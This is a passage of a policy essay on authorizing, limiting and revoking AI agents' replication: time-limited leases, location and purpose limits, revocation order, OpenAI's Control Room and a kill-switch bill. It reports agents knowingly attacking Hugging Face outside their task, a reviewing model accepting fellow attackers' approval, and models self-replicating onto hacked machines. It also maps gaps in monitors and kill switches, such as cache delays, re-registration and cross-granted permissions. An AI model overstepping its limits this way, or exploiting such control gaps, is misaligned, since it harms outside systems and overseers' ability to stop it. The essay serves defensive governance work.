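For files that everyone uses and hardly anyone changes, Gray and Cheriton proposed that the server periodically send one message extending every workstation's lease. When somebody wants to change such a file, the server leaves it out of the next message and waits for the existing leases to expire. An operator could do the same with AI copies, sending 96 messages a day instead of handling 96,000 requests. But the server would no longer track who holds a lease, so the operator would lose count of her copies, and an unauthorized copy might receive the extension too. Individual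 renewals take more work, but they provide a regular count, which the operator needs anyway to enforce a limit on the number of copies.

Nobody can make 96,000 decisions a day, so software has to grant nearly all renewals automatically. If it grants all of them, the permission lasts until the operator revokes it. She can still stop the copies quickly, but nothing ever prompts her to consider whether she should.

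The obvious solution is to use two time limits. Software renews the 15-minute leases only while a longer permission is in force, and only a human can renew the longer permission. If it lasts 90 days, that person decides about four times a year. The Army Corps of Engineers' nationwide permits work similarly, with a five-year limit. Agents must have no say in the human's renewal. Under *AESP*, every request for review already goes to the human.

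A person can also renew a permission without thinking. She is less likely to do this if the renewal form lists how many copies the system made, the most that ran at once, and what has changed since she last approved the permission.

### Expiry when the system changes

A ninety-day permission may be too long if the company replaces the model after a week, and needlessly short if nothing changes for a year. It could instead end when the system changes.

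L3M already handles one kind of approval this way. Agents may edit the instructions for building a program, but they can't run them until a human has read and approved them. The software then stores a hash of the approved text, a short code computed from its exact contents. If anyone changes even one character, the hash no longer matches and the software won't run the instructions, even if nobody notices the change or withdraws the approval.

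A permission to replicate could include hashes of the model's weights, its instructions and its list of tools. In the earlier example of the customer service system that gained the power to issue refunds, the permission would have ended in August, when the other team added the tool. No instance with that power could have started until somebody approved it.

Requiring a new approval after every change to an agent could easily become a nuisance. A company that corrects spelling mistakes in its agent's instructions every few days would need a new approval each time, and the approver would soon stop reading the requests. The company could instead end the permission only when the weights or tools change, and simply record changes to the instructions. But a short sentence in the instructions can matter more than a new tool, for instance if it tells the agent to use a separate sub-agent for every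 file. A reasonable compromise is to have somebody other than the agent classify each edit as minor or major, and require a new approval only for major ones, though some edits will be misclassified.

Customers of a hosted model don't have its weights, so they can't compute a hash of them. They have to rely on the developer to give each version a distinct name and to announce changes. Tools are easier to check. Zhou and Zhang describe a scheme in which the provider of a tool signs each version of its definition, including the permissions the tool needs. Software could end an authorization when a new version needs more permissions.

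Some agents also change themselves. L3M lets agents write new tools and use them without further approval, on the grounds that such a tool can't access anything the agent couldn't already access. That rule is sensible for deciding what an agent may use, but it works less well for deciding how many copies to allow, because fifty agents that have written themselves better tools can do more than the fifty the human approved, even with the same permissions.

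### Services that can't simply stop

Suppose a hospital uses AI agents to answer its appointment line, and their permission expires at midnight on a Saturday. The person who could renew it is on holiday. On Sunday morning, patients can't get through, even though nothing is wrong with the agents.

Part of this is bad planning. The permission could be set to expire on a Tuesday morning, with warnings sent for a month beforehand and a second person named who can renew it. People still miss deadlines, though, so what happens at expiry also matters.

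An authorization can expire in stages. The hospital's software could first stop making new copies while the existing ones finish their calls. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, does something similar on a small scale. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), when a sub-agent reaches its deadline, the software gives it one final turn to produce its output.

The permission could also shrink before it ends. The hospital might state in advance that if nobody renews the permission for 50 agents, 10 may continue for another two weeks. A human has explicitly approved those 10, so this differs from treating silence as consent. The fallback has to end after those two weeks, or it becomes a permanent permission for 10.

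Tomašev and colleagues would be stricter in some cases. Where a long chain of agents makes it unclear who is accountable, they suggest that an agent either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or halt and ask the human for renewed authority. Halting is fine for a research project that can wait a few days, but not for an emergency line.

If a hospital can't cope when its agents' permission lapses, as the objection supposes, it also can't cope when somebody has to stop them because they are giving patients dangerous advice. It needs another way to answer the phone in either case, such as a few people on call. Once it has one, a missed renewal causes only expense and inconvenience.

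## Should an authorization limit where copies run and what they are for?

The engineer's setting would also allow 50 instances to run in another country and write advertisements. An authorization to replicate should rule this out by limiting both location and purpose. Software can enforce a location limit fairly well, but it can enforce a purpose limit only approximately.

### Ways to define a location

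| Unit | How operators usually enforce it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The software that assigns programs to machines uses only those on a list | Someone adds a machine to the list |
| Cloud account | The agent's credentials work only in that account | The agent obtains credentials for another account |
| Network | A firewall allows connections only to listed addresses | A listed service passes requests on to unlisted addresses |
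| Data-centre region | The account refuses requests to start machines elsewhere | The rule doesn't control where the agent sends data |
| Country | The operator permits only regions in that country | People abroad may still control the machines |
| Organisation | Contracts and separate accounts | No single check covers all the providers that the organisation uses |

Companies already restrict where programs run for security, cost and privacy. In Kubernetes, an operator can label certain machines and require a program to run only on those. The large cloud providers let an administrator block new machines outside chosen regions, whether the request comes from an engineer, an autoscaler or an agent.

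The parts of an AI agent can be in different places, so a location limit has to specify which parts it covers. A coding agent's model may run in the developer's data centre while its commands run on a rented machine in Frankfurt and its notes sit on a laptop in Leeds. A company worried about privacy will care most about where the data goes. For a ban on replication, the weights and saved states matter more, because someone could start another instance from them.

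Location can also be a condition of a single permission. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) gives the example of an email agent that may read an employee's mailbox only inside the corporate network. Another condition in the paper, "valid only on secure hardware", specifies a kind of machine rather than a particular one. The software checks the condition each time the agent uses the permission, whereas an ordinary access token's contents stay the same once it is issued. If the agent delegates to another agent, the scope must narrow, so a copy's permission could be valid in fewer places than its parent's but never in more. Ibrahim and Li proved some properties of this design and measured how much it slows down checks, using large synthetic sets of permissions rather than working agents.

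A check on an address can fail if the address leads somewhere unexpected. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called ZTAC that works out which object a request will reach, decides whether to allow it, and then checks again at the moment of use that the request reaches that object. Some products enforce the boundary from outside the agent's machine. According to Blycha and colleagues, a platform that NVIDIA launched in September 2026 confines each agent to a sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine any agent that tries to leave.

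Telling an agent that it is in a closed environment does not confine it there. In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left the environments connected to the internet, and that Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, which was much more work than checking the network connection beforehand would have been. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

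### Whether anyone can stop the copy

Location matters mainly because it determines who can find a copy and stop it. Suppose the engineer's company has one copy of an agent in its own cloud account, a second in the account of a customer that bought the agent, and a third on a machine that belongs to neither.

The company can find the first instance by listing the machines in its account. It can then shut down that machine and delete its disk without asking anyone.

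The customer controls the second machine. If the agent depends on a model that the company hosts, the company can cut off access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If the company delivered the weights as well, it has to ask the customer to stop the machine, and the customer may not want to. It may also be unclear whose authorization the instance runs under, since the customer may have issued its own. A sensible contract would name a person at the customer who must stop the agent within a set time of being asked.

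The company may not know that the third instance exists. If it finds out, it needs help from the machine's owner, who may be a stranger.

*AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) describes tests in which AI models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the tests measured the models' ability to do this, not their inclination, and that models without access to their own weights copied an open model's weights instead. A developer that keeps a model's weights out of its agents' reach therefore already effectively limits where copies of that model can run, but not where its agents might install an open model.

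Most of these limits depend on a capable model needing a data centre, where a provider can find it and turn it off. Blycha and colleagues, citing Anthropic research from October 2026, say that models may soon be able to replicate without one. If that happens, cloud providers will be less able to help enforce the limits.

An authorization could limit where copies run based on whether the company can stop them there, rather than on geography, because the approver mainly needs to be able to stop the copies. A machine in Singapore in the company's own account is easier to stop than one in a customer's office across the street. The authorization could permit copies only where a named person can stop them within 15 minutes, and list the accounts that meet this requirement. Countries would still matter because export rules may forbid running a copy abroad even if the company could stop it in seconds.

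### The Hugging Face incident

An agent can also do harm far from where it runs. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, some of the agents being tested attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI confirms in its technical report that the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July.

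METR's numbers are estimates. Its two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and they left much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes, because the transcripts were so long. But the attacking agents almost certainly came from OpenAI's own evaluation runs, which launched tens of thousands of agents, with further sets on 10 and 11 July. Presumably nobody approved each agent separately. Someone at OpenAI decided to run the evaluation, and software started as many agents as the evaluation required, so the decision was effectively a standing authorization.

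Whether a location limit would have helped depends on what it covered. A rule that the model may run only on OpenAI's machines would have permitted all 700 agents, provided the model stayed there. The agents attacked Hugging Face by getting its servers to run their commands, which doesn't require a copy of the model on those servers. The relevant limit was on network access. OpenAI had given the agents no direct internet connection, but they could reach shared internal services that were connected to the internet. OpenAI concluded that this restriction was insufficient and that it also had to prevent agents from changing their own network boundaries. An agent that can change those boundaries is in much the same position as one that can raise its own maximum number of instances.

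The agents were in OpenAI's own research environment, so OpenAI could have stopped them at any time, but nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the attack a day later. It reported that all work with the main family of models had been shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more model version from that family, which had seen little use. A location limit therefore makes it possible to stop a copy, but someone still has to monitor what the copies do, and even a company that owns all the machines may need time to find every copy.

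The agents' instructions also limited their purpose to attacking a particular practice target through one specified weakness. According to METR, the agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside this task. They went ahead because they hoped to learn how the test was scored and were inclined to help the other agents.

Part of the trouble was that some tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. An agent that can't achieve its permitted purpose has nothing useful left to do within its authorization, and these agents had been trained to be very persistent. A purpose limit should therefore include an instruction for what the agent must do if it fails, and "stop and report" would be a reasonable default.

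### Why purpose is harder to check

A computer can compare an address with a list or a date with a clock, but to decide whether an act serves "customer support", it has to interpret both the act and the phrase. A support agent that looks up 3,000 customers' orders may be answering many complaints about late deliveries or compiling a list for the marketing team. The database query is the same in both cases, and so is the request for 40 more copies to do the work.

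Completing a task doesn't show that an agent stayed within its authority either, as Zhou and Zhang point out. In their example, an assistant has to prepare a report from records. It can process them locally or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to another party. The user might get the same report either way.

**Fixed rules** translate the purpose into conditions that software can check. The engineer could let the support agent start a helper only while a customer's request is open, and let helpers read orders but not payroll. Such rules are predictable, and a clever argument can't override them. But they can block useful helpers and permit unnecessary ones. The open-request rule blocks a helper that would have prepared answers before a product recall, because no customer has written in yet. It also permits extra helpers if the agent keeps an old request open, or files a new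 one itself, in order to start more. Zhou and Zhang note that such rules are limited by what the software can observe and by how faithfully someone has translated the original requirement.

Ibrahim and Li consider it infeasible to list every action an agent may take, because agents come up with new ones. They would instead limit which resources an agent can access, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. Such limits are much easier to enforce, but they only loosely match the authorization's purpose, since an agent with access to the proposals could still rewrite them to favour one supplier.

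**Task-specific permissions** are created for one job and end with it. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, a system that selects permissions to cover an agent's plan. If an agent planned to review eight files with eight helpers, a similar system could permit eight helpers, each with access to one file. That limit would be much tighter than "code review" and would restrict number and duration as well as purpose.

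The weakness is that the agent writes the plan. The same job might need eight helpers under one plan and eighty under another, and permissions that fit the second plan exactly would still be too broad. Plans are also incomplete at the start, since an agent may learn partway through the job that it needs another helper. If the software refuses, the job fails needlessly, but if it lets the agent revise the plan freely, the original limit barely constrains the agent. Conseca, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, derives the permissions from sources designated as trusted, which should make it harder for a malicious document to widen them.

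**A second model** can judge whether each act fits the purpose. It could classify preparing for a recall as customer support, which a fixed rule would probably miss. But an act can be useful without being permitted. Starting 500 copies, for example, might well help a support agent answer customers faster. Task Shield, also in the survey, checks whether an act contributes to the user's task, and Zhou and Zhang stress that such a check doesn't by itself give the agent any authority. In OpenAI's view, the agents attacked Hugging Face as a by-product of trying to solve their tasks, so a judge that looked only at whether an act might help could have let some of the attack through.

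There is some evidence on how well models do as judges. OpenAI offers a review mode in Codex in which another model examines actions that need special permission. It wasn't in use during the July tests, but OpenAI later tried it on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI also found that its normal product software and instructions, which encourage agents to stay within bounds, could cut the tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. Both results are encouraging, but they are preliminary and come from the company whose agents caused the incident. Even a limit that works most of the time could fail many times when tens of thousands of agents are running.

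METR had less encouraging results when it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. The model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and the reviewing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first may have *overstated* the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from the other agents. METR was using the model to analyse a finished incident, not to block actions, and thinks that better instructions could partly solve such problems. Still, a model that accepts fellow attackers' approval as permission would not be much use for enforcing an authorization.

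Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that anyone who can influence what an agent reads can influence how it interprets its situation. This presumably also applies to a judge that reads the same documents. Dykstra adds that when an agent approves something, nobody is responsible for the approval unless the people who built the system have assigned that responsibility. A company that relies on a model's judgment of purpose should therefore name a person who is responsible for that judgment.

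Combining the methods can partly make up for the weaknesses of each. Fixed rules can set an outer boundary, such as no access to payroll and no copies outside the account. Task-specific permissions can then narrow what each helper may do, and a model can refuse or escalate acts that look out of place. The model shouldn't be able to loosen the rules or permissions, so that if it misjudges the purpose, the damage stays within limits that a human chose.

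### Unauthorized copies and unauthorized acts

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Did the 700 agents also become unauthorized copies when they joined the attack?

One view is that only the copies' acts were unauthorized. OpenAI permitted the copies when its evaluation started them, and nothing they did afterwards can change that. A bank clerk who steals from the till has done something her employer never allowed, but the bank still hired her. On this view, a ban on unauthorized replication doesn't cover the attack, which is a matter for the laws on computer crime and negligence. Those laws may be enough. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including this one. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public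 by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. Neither claim depends on whether the copies were authorized.

The opposing view is that an authorization can cover a copy's continued existence as well as its creation. A visitor who enters a country legally on a student visa may lose the right to stay if she never attends a class. If OpenAI had permitted the agents to run only while they worked on their assigned tasks, each one that joined the attack would have been running without permission from then on. This gives the operator clear grounds to stop such a copy at once, even before anyone has worked out what harm it did.

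But the second view is too harsh if it applies to every lapse. A support agent that helps a customer with a crossword is acting outside its purpose. If that made it an unauthorized copy, a company with 50 instances might cross an international red line several times a day. Regulators would have to ignore most breaches, and companies would have a reason to write purposes so broad that nothing could fall outside them.

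Location is different, because software doesn't move as a person does. To "move" an agent to another machine, something has to create a copy there and, usually, delete the original. If an agent does this outside its permitted locations, it has made a new copy that the authorization never covered. There is no need to ask whether an old copy has lost its permission. (A laptop that someone carries across a border is an exception, since the copy has changed country without anyone making a new one.)

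An agent that abandons its purpose, by contrast, is still the same copy on the same machine. Its actions are unauthorized, but no replication has taken place unless it then starts other copies. Suppose one of the 700 agents had used a permitted tool to start three helpers for the attack. It would have been permitted to start helpers only for its assigned task, so the three would have been unauthorized copies from the beginning, even if they ran in the right place and did not exceed any limit on the number of copies.

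This suggests a fairly simple rule that whether a copy is authorized should depend on where it runs and what it was made for. Later misconduct by an authorized copy should count as an unauthorized act, and serious misconduct should end its permission to keep running or make more copies. An investigator could apply this rule to most cases without tracking an agent's intentions at every moment, but she would still have to establish why the agent started its helpers.

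### Whether the law should mention purpose

Neither the Beijing statement nor the later campaign's wording mentions purpose. One argument for adding it to the legal definition of prohibited replication is that the same copying may be harmless or dangerous depending on what it is for. A system that copies itself to a second server as a backup does much the same thing as one that copies itself there to survive a planned shutdown. If the law doesn't distinguish between them, forbidding the second kind is left to operators, and an operator could simply authorize copying for "any lawful business use". Blycha and colleagues make the related point that rules a company writes and enforces by itself may determine which resources an agent can reach, but don't settle the authority under which it acts.

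One argument for leaving purpose to the operator's own rules is that purpose is hard to prove. An inspector can't look up why a system made a copy. It is also unclear whose purpose would count. In Arbel and colleagues' story about the slow internet connection, the user wanted faster internet, the company presumably wanted a satisfied customer, and the agent that started seventeen copies may have had its own reasons or none at all. A purpose test could also help offenders. A developer whose system had spread to strangers' machines could claim to have been studying replication, and a prosecutor might struggle to disprove it.

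A law could instead require every authorization to state a purpose without prescribing what it must be. European data protection law takes roughly this approach, requiring organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" but letting them specify most of those purposes themselves. Under a similar rule for replication, an inspector would check whether somebody had written down a purpose before the system made the copies, and whether that purpose was narrow enough to rule out some uses. A developer who claimed to have been doing research would have to produce a document from before the copies spread. The operator's own rules would settle the details, such as whether a support agent may help with a crossword.

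The law could address copies meant to survive a shutdown by restricting the location of copies. Such a copy is dangerous mainly because it is somewhere the operator can't stop it. A rule against copies in such places would apply regardless of why the copy was made, and wouldn't affect ordinary backups in the company's own account.

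## How is a standing authorization withdrawn?

Suppose the engineer's service is running all 50 permitted instances when she learns that 20 of them are sending customers' addresses to strangers. She stops those 20, but a minute later the service is back to 50 instances because she never changed the number the software is set to maintain.

### Three acts and their order

Withdrawing a standing authorization means deciding to end it early, but the decision does not take effect by itself. An operator carries it out through three separate acts, and each leaves a gap if done alone.

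| Act | What it ends | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid new copies | Further copying by the routes she has closed | Existing copies carry on |
| Revoke credentials | Access to models, data and services that check credentials | Processes keep running and can do anything that needs no credential |
| Stop the processes | Those particular instances | An autoscaler or another agent starts replacements |

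When the engineer stopped 20 instances, Kubernetes started 20 more, because the autoscaler had set the number of instances to 50 and only 30 were still running. Lowering that number to 30 by hand wouldn't have worked for long either. If 50 instances were 60% busy, which was the autoscaler's target, the same work would keep 30 instances 100% busy, and the autoscaler's formula would raise the number back to 30 × 100 / 60 = 50.

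She therefore has to lower the maximum. If the company keeps the maximum in a file that software applies automatically, she must change the file as well as the live setting, or the software may restore the old number. When she lowers the maximum to 30, Kubernetes chooses which 20 instances to stop, so she should first mark the faulty ones for removal. To end the whole service, she can set the desired number of instances to zero. Kubernetes then stops every instance and suspends the autoscaler until somebody raises the number.

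ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, gives administrators a control that stops the plans agents are already carrying out. To keep an agent from starting again during an investigation, an administrator can separately switch off its trigger (the event that starts it) or set the agent's status to off.

Agents are harder to stop than web servers because they can start copies in more ways. Suppose 20 agents each start a helper every 10 seconds, and an operator stops one agent a second. The agents start two helpers a second at first, so the total grows even as she stops them. If she first turns off the tool for starting helpers, she can stop all 20 in 20 seconds.

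The operator should revoke an agent's credentials before stopping its processes, since an agent with a working key could rent a machine elsewhere while she is still stopping them. But revoking credentials too early can also fail if something can still restart the agent's sandbox. Blycha and colleagues describe OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, which issues new credentials when a sandbox restarts and invalidates the old ones. This protects against stolen credentials, but it may also give new ones to an agent whose credentials the operator has revoked.

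The usual sequence should therefore be:

1. Forbid new copies. Lower the maximum, turn off the tools that agents use to start other agents, cancel any starts already scheduled, and stop issuing credentials.
2. Revoke the credentials that existing copies hold.
3. Stop the processes.
4. Wait until the withdrawal has had time to reach every part of the system, then count the copies again.

If the agents are doing serious harm every second, the operator may reasonably revoke their credentials first. She then has to revoke credentials again after she forbids new copies, because replacements may have received new ones in the meantime.

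### How a withdrawal reaches each copy

Axios noted in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that companies can turn off individual servers, but no single switch shuts down a powerful AI system because it runs across many computers. The operator needs a way to make her withdrawal of the authorization take effect on all of them.

She can use a central service that sends a notice to every copy, or to the software that controls it. Notices travel quickly, and the service uses almost no resources until there is a notice to send. But it needs an address for every copy, and a notice can get lost.

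Alternatively, software can check with the central service before each copy acts. The operator then doesn't need to know where the copies are. If she has forgotten about one, the software will still refuse its next request. The drawback is that the service has to answer many checks. If 1,000 copies each make two requests a second, that is 2,000 checks a second.

Caching reduces this load by storing an answer and reusing it for a while. If the software keeps each copy's answer for 30 seconds, the service handles only about 33 checks a second, but a copy may carry on for up to 30 seconds after the withdrawal.

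Blycha and colleagues combine the two methods. In their design, a central system sends the revocation to the interlocks (the software that checks each agent's acts) and then records it in a public registry. A business that deals with the agent may rely on a cached copy of the registry. If the revocation notice doesn't reach it, the business may keep accepting the credential until the credential expires, so a short lease also limits the damage from a lost notice.

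This delay can cost the operator money. At common law, someone who has presented an agent as authorized stays bound to outsiders who deal with the agent in good faith and don't know that its authority has ended. Blycha and colleagues cite *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879 in which a man had to pay a trader who didn't know that the man's insanity had ended his agent's authority. If courts applied the same rule to AI agents, an operator might have to pay for 40 machines that her agent rented a minute after she withdrew its permission.

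Blycha and colleagues would let the parties agree in their contract that a recorded revocation counts as notice. They accept that binding anyone outside the contract depends on legislation. Their design also records when the authority ended and when the agent stopped, so a court could see how long the gap was.

The designer of a checking system also has to decide what happens when the check is unavailable. If the software allows requests during an outage, anyone who can overload or disconnect the central service, possibly including the agents themselves, can cancel every withdrawal. If the software refuses requests, an agent that disconnects the service only cuts itself off. But an ordinary fault would also stop every harmless copy, which could leave the hospital's patients unable to get through on the appointment line.

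Refusing to start new copies is the better default, since a short wait for one rarely hurts anyone. For existing copies that do urgent work, the software could rely on the last cached answer for a few more minutes. The operator should count those minutes as part of the longest delay before a withdrawal takes effect.

### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a system that checks before model output and refuses by default. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system covers every research workload in which a model produces output, including agents in training and evaluation as well as data processing. The steps, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes them, are roughly these:

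1. A researcher starts a job, such as an evaluation. The job's program registers with Control Room and receives a job identifier.
2. The program attaches this identifier to each request for model output.
3. The inference engine, which runs the model on its chips, asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If it may, the model produces the output.
5. If a person or monitoring system has told Control Room to stop the job, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

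Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, adds that any research job involving agents must have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough. OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers' own programs are scattered and change often, while the engines are fewer and work uniformly. This also means a job can be shut down without its cooperation.

If Control Room goes down, the engines refuse all requests. OpenAI has therefore accepted that a fault in one service could halt its research. That risk is easier to accept for experiments than for a product with paying customers.

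A stop takes up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system caches permissions to handle the number of requests. OpenAI hopes to reduce this delay to zero. In 35 seconds, an autoscaler at Kubernetes's default speed could double a service twice, from 10 instances to 40, if the service's maximum allowed it.

OpenAI's post measures the 35 seconds from the decision to intervene, but the fuller definition quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* measures them from when Control Room receives the instruction. The fuller definition therefore excludes any time the person who decides spends finding someone who can send the instruction, even if that takes ten minutes.

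Neither definition includes the time it takes to notice a problem. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert takes 30 minutes and someone orders a stop immediately, the agents will have had 30 minutes and 35 seconds before they stop. Eliminating the 35 seconds would shorten this by about 2%. OpenAI would gain much more from faster detection, though the monitoring already uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the output it monitors.

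CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results, or figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many stops followed false alarms. The 35-second figure is therefore OpenAI's own claim, and there's no public evidence yet of how the system performs in a real emergency.

Control Room mainly revokes permission and doesn't stop processes. After a stop order, the job's surrounding program may keep running and requesting output, which the engine refuses. A script that an agent wrote earlier could presumably keep sending web requests, because it no longer needs the model. If an agent had already installed an open model on someone else's machine, that model would run without any permission check by Control Room. Someone still has to stop the surrounding program and look for anything else it started.

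The system acts on whole jobs, and one job can use several models and engines. If an evaluation with 1,200 agents ran as one job, a single instruction would cut off all of them, including any that had done nothing wrong. That is useful in an emergency, but the same program might be able to register again as a new job under the same safety case, with a new identifier. To forbid new copies as well, OpenAI would have to suspend the safety case or block the program from registering.

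OpenAI has installed Control Room only on its research systems. The systems that serve its customers are more centralized, and OpenAI already had other ways to shut down models on them.

### Withdrawal through a chain of agents

An operator who withdraws an agent's authorization usually wants to stop its sub-agents too. According to Blycha and colleagues, Kolt warns that stopping an agent may require action against each of its sub-agents. Two designs would let the operator stop them all with one instruction.

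Eisenach and colleagues explain that when someone retires an agent in L3M, the Amazon researchers' software for groups of agents, the software removes the agent's working folder and deletes the record of its permissions, so nothing can run as that agent again. L3M uses its record of which agent started which to retire all the agent's descendants too, starting with the last generation. In the earlier tree of 156 agents, it would retire the 125 in the last generation, then the 25 above them, then the 5, and finally the original.

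If the software works upwards, an interruption doesn't leave agents running whose parents have been retired. But the 25 parents still exist while the software retires their children, and they could start new ones. A system that works in this order should therefore block every agent in the tree from starting others before it retires any.

Blycha and colleagues use credentials instead. Each sub-agent's credential derives from its parent's, so revoking one invalidates every credential below it. This works only if whoever receives a credential checks the whole chain. For example, the recipient must refuse a third-generation helper's credential if its grandparent's has been revoked, even if nobody has revoked the helper's own. With a single entry, the operator can make all 156 credentials fail at their next check, without the agents' cooperation.

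L3M removes the agents' ability to run, while revoking credentials only removes their authority to deal with others. An agent without a valid credential may keep running and using whatever is on its own machine. Revocation also doesn't directly affect a copy an agent made outside the permitted chain, because that copy never had a derived credential.

Withdrawal gets more complicated when a copy has permission from two sources. In L3M, for example, an agent can receive permissions from a grandparent as well as its parent. L3M checks a later grant against the permissions of whoever issued it, not those of every ancestor. Suppose a support agent starts a helper and lets it read orders, and the manager agent above them later lets the helper issue refunds. If the company retires the support agent, L3M also retires the helper because it sits below the support agent in the tree, so the refunds stop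 even though nobody withdrew the manager's grant.

Databases usually work the other way. In SQL, the standard language for managing them, a user who has received the same right from two colleagues keeps it if only one of them revokes it. This rule is sensible for an employee who needs to read a table, but it would create a loophole for AI copies. Two agents could each give the other permission to continue, and those permissions would remain after the operator withdrew the original authorization. To prevent this, a permission should count only if an unbroken chain connects it to a human decision that is still in force.

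It also helps to separate a copy's permission to exist from its permission to do particular things. Suppose the support team authorized a copy, and the billing team later let it read invoices. If the support team withdraws its authorization, the copy should stop, because the billing team only gave it permission to read invoices. If the billing team wants to keep the copy, it can issue its own authorization.

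Timing can also complicate withdrawal. For example, an agent might make ten copies in April under one team's authorization and receive a second authorization from another team in May, before the first team withdraws in June. The second team may never have heard of the ten copies, so its authorization shouldn't cover them unless it explicitly includes them. A register of which authorization each copy was made under would make such cases much easier to settle.

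### Abrupt stops and narrower permissions

Stopping an agent suddenly can do damage if it has taken money out of one account but not yet paid it into another, or has changed only half the records in a database. If the engineer stops 50 support instances at noon, every customer in the middle of a conversation has to start again. Kolt notes that shutting down an agent may be impractical when doing so would cause large economic losses. Blycha and colleagues would narrow such an agent's permissions instead of revoking them.

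For the hospital's appointment line, the operator could first forbid new copies and new calls. She could then let each agent finish its current call with only the access it needs for that call, and stop it when the caller hangs up. Most agents would stop within a few minutes, and no patient would be cut off while booking an appointment.

Narrowing permissions gradually is a poor plan if the agents are telling callers to take the wrong medicine. It's also risky if the agents might resist, because they could infer from each new restriction that a shutdown is coming and prepare for it. The operator should do it only when the remaining permissions are harmless enough to leave in place in the meantime. If she can't tell what an agent is doing, it's safer to cut off its credentials and repair the database afterwards.

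In Blycha and colleagues' design, a revocation takes effect only after any notice period in the parties' contract has ended. A week's notice may be reasonable when a customer pays late, but it is far too long when an agent has copied itself outside its permitted machines, which can trigger revocation under their scheme. A contract could suspend copying immediately and keep the notice period for the rest of the agent's work.

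Slowing agents down can also increase their number if an autoscaler is still active. Suppose the autoscaler responds to the number of waiting requests. If the operator halves the speed of each instance, the queue grows and the autoscaler starts more instances. To prevent this, she would have to lower the maximum number of instances before reducing their speed.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it on 23 July 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and someone will have to introduce it again.

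Lieu's published text, dated 13 July, would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. Companies would have to remain able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The rules would apply to a company that offers an AI system to others through a hosted service or something similar, if the system took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned the company and its affiliates at least $500 million in the previous year. The Secretary would update these definitions every year.

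The Secretary would have to consider whether to require gradual measures as well, such as slowing output, disabling a capability, or moving essential work to a backup or an earlier version, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill therefore allows gradual measures before a shutdown but doesn't require them.

After a serious incident, the Secretary could order a company to act. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, notify operators and users where it could, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or technical records. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The penalty for violating the provisions on these orders could reach $20 million a day.

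The incidents that would justify an order include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. But they don't include anything that happens in red-teaming (adversarial testing) or other structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation, so OpenAI could have argued that the emergency power didn't apply. The government could have replied that an attack on another company's live systems was no longer part of a structured test. The bill would be better if it settled this, because tests with weak safeguards are an obvious place for an emergency to start.

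The bill contains nothing about the number of copies, sub-agents or replication. The closest it comes is to treat a system as out of control if it gains unauthorized access to its own weights while pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. That example wouldn't cover an agent that starts 500 copies through a permitted tool, because the agent doesn't have to access its weights to do so.

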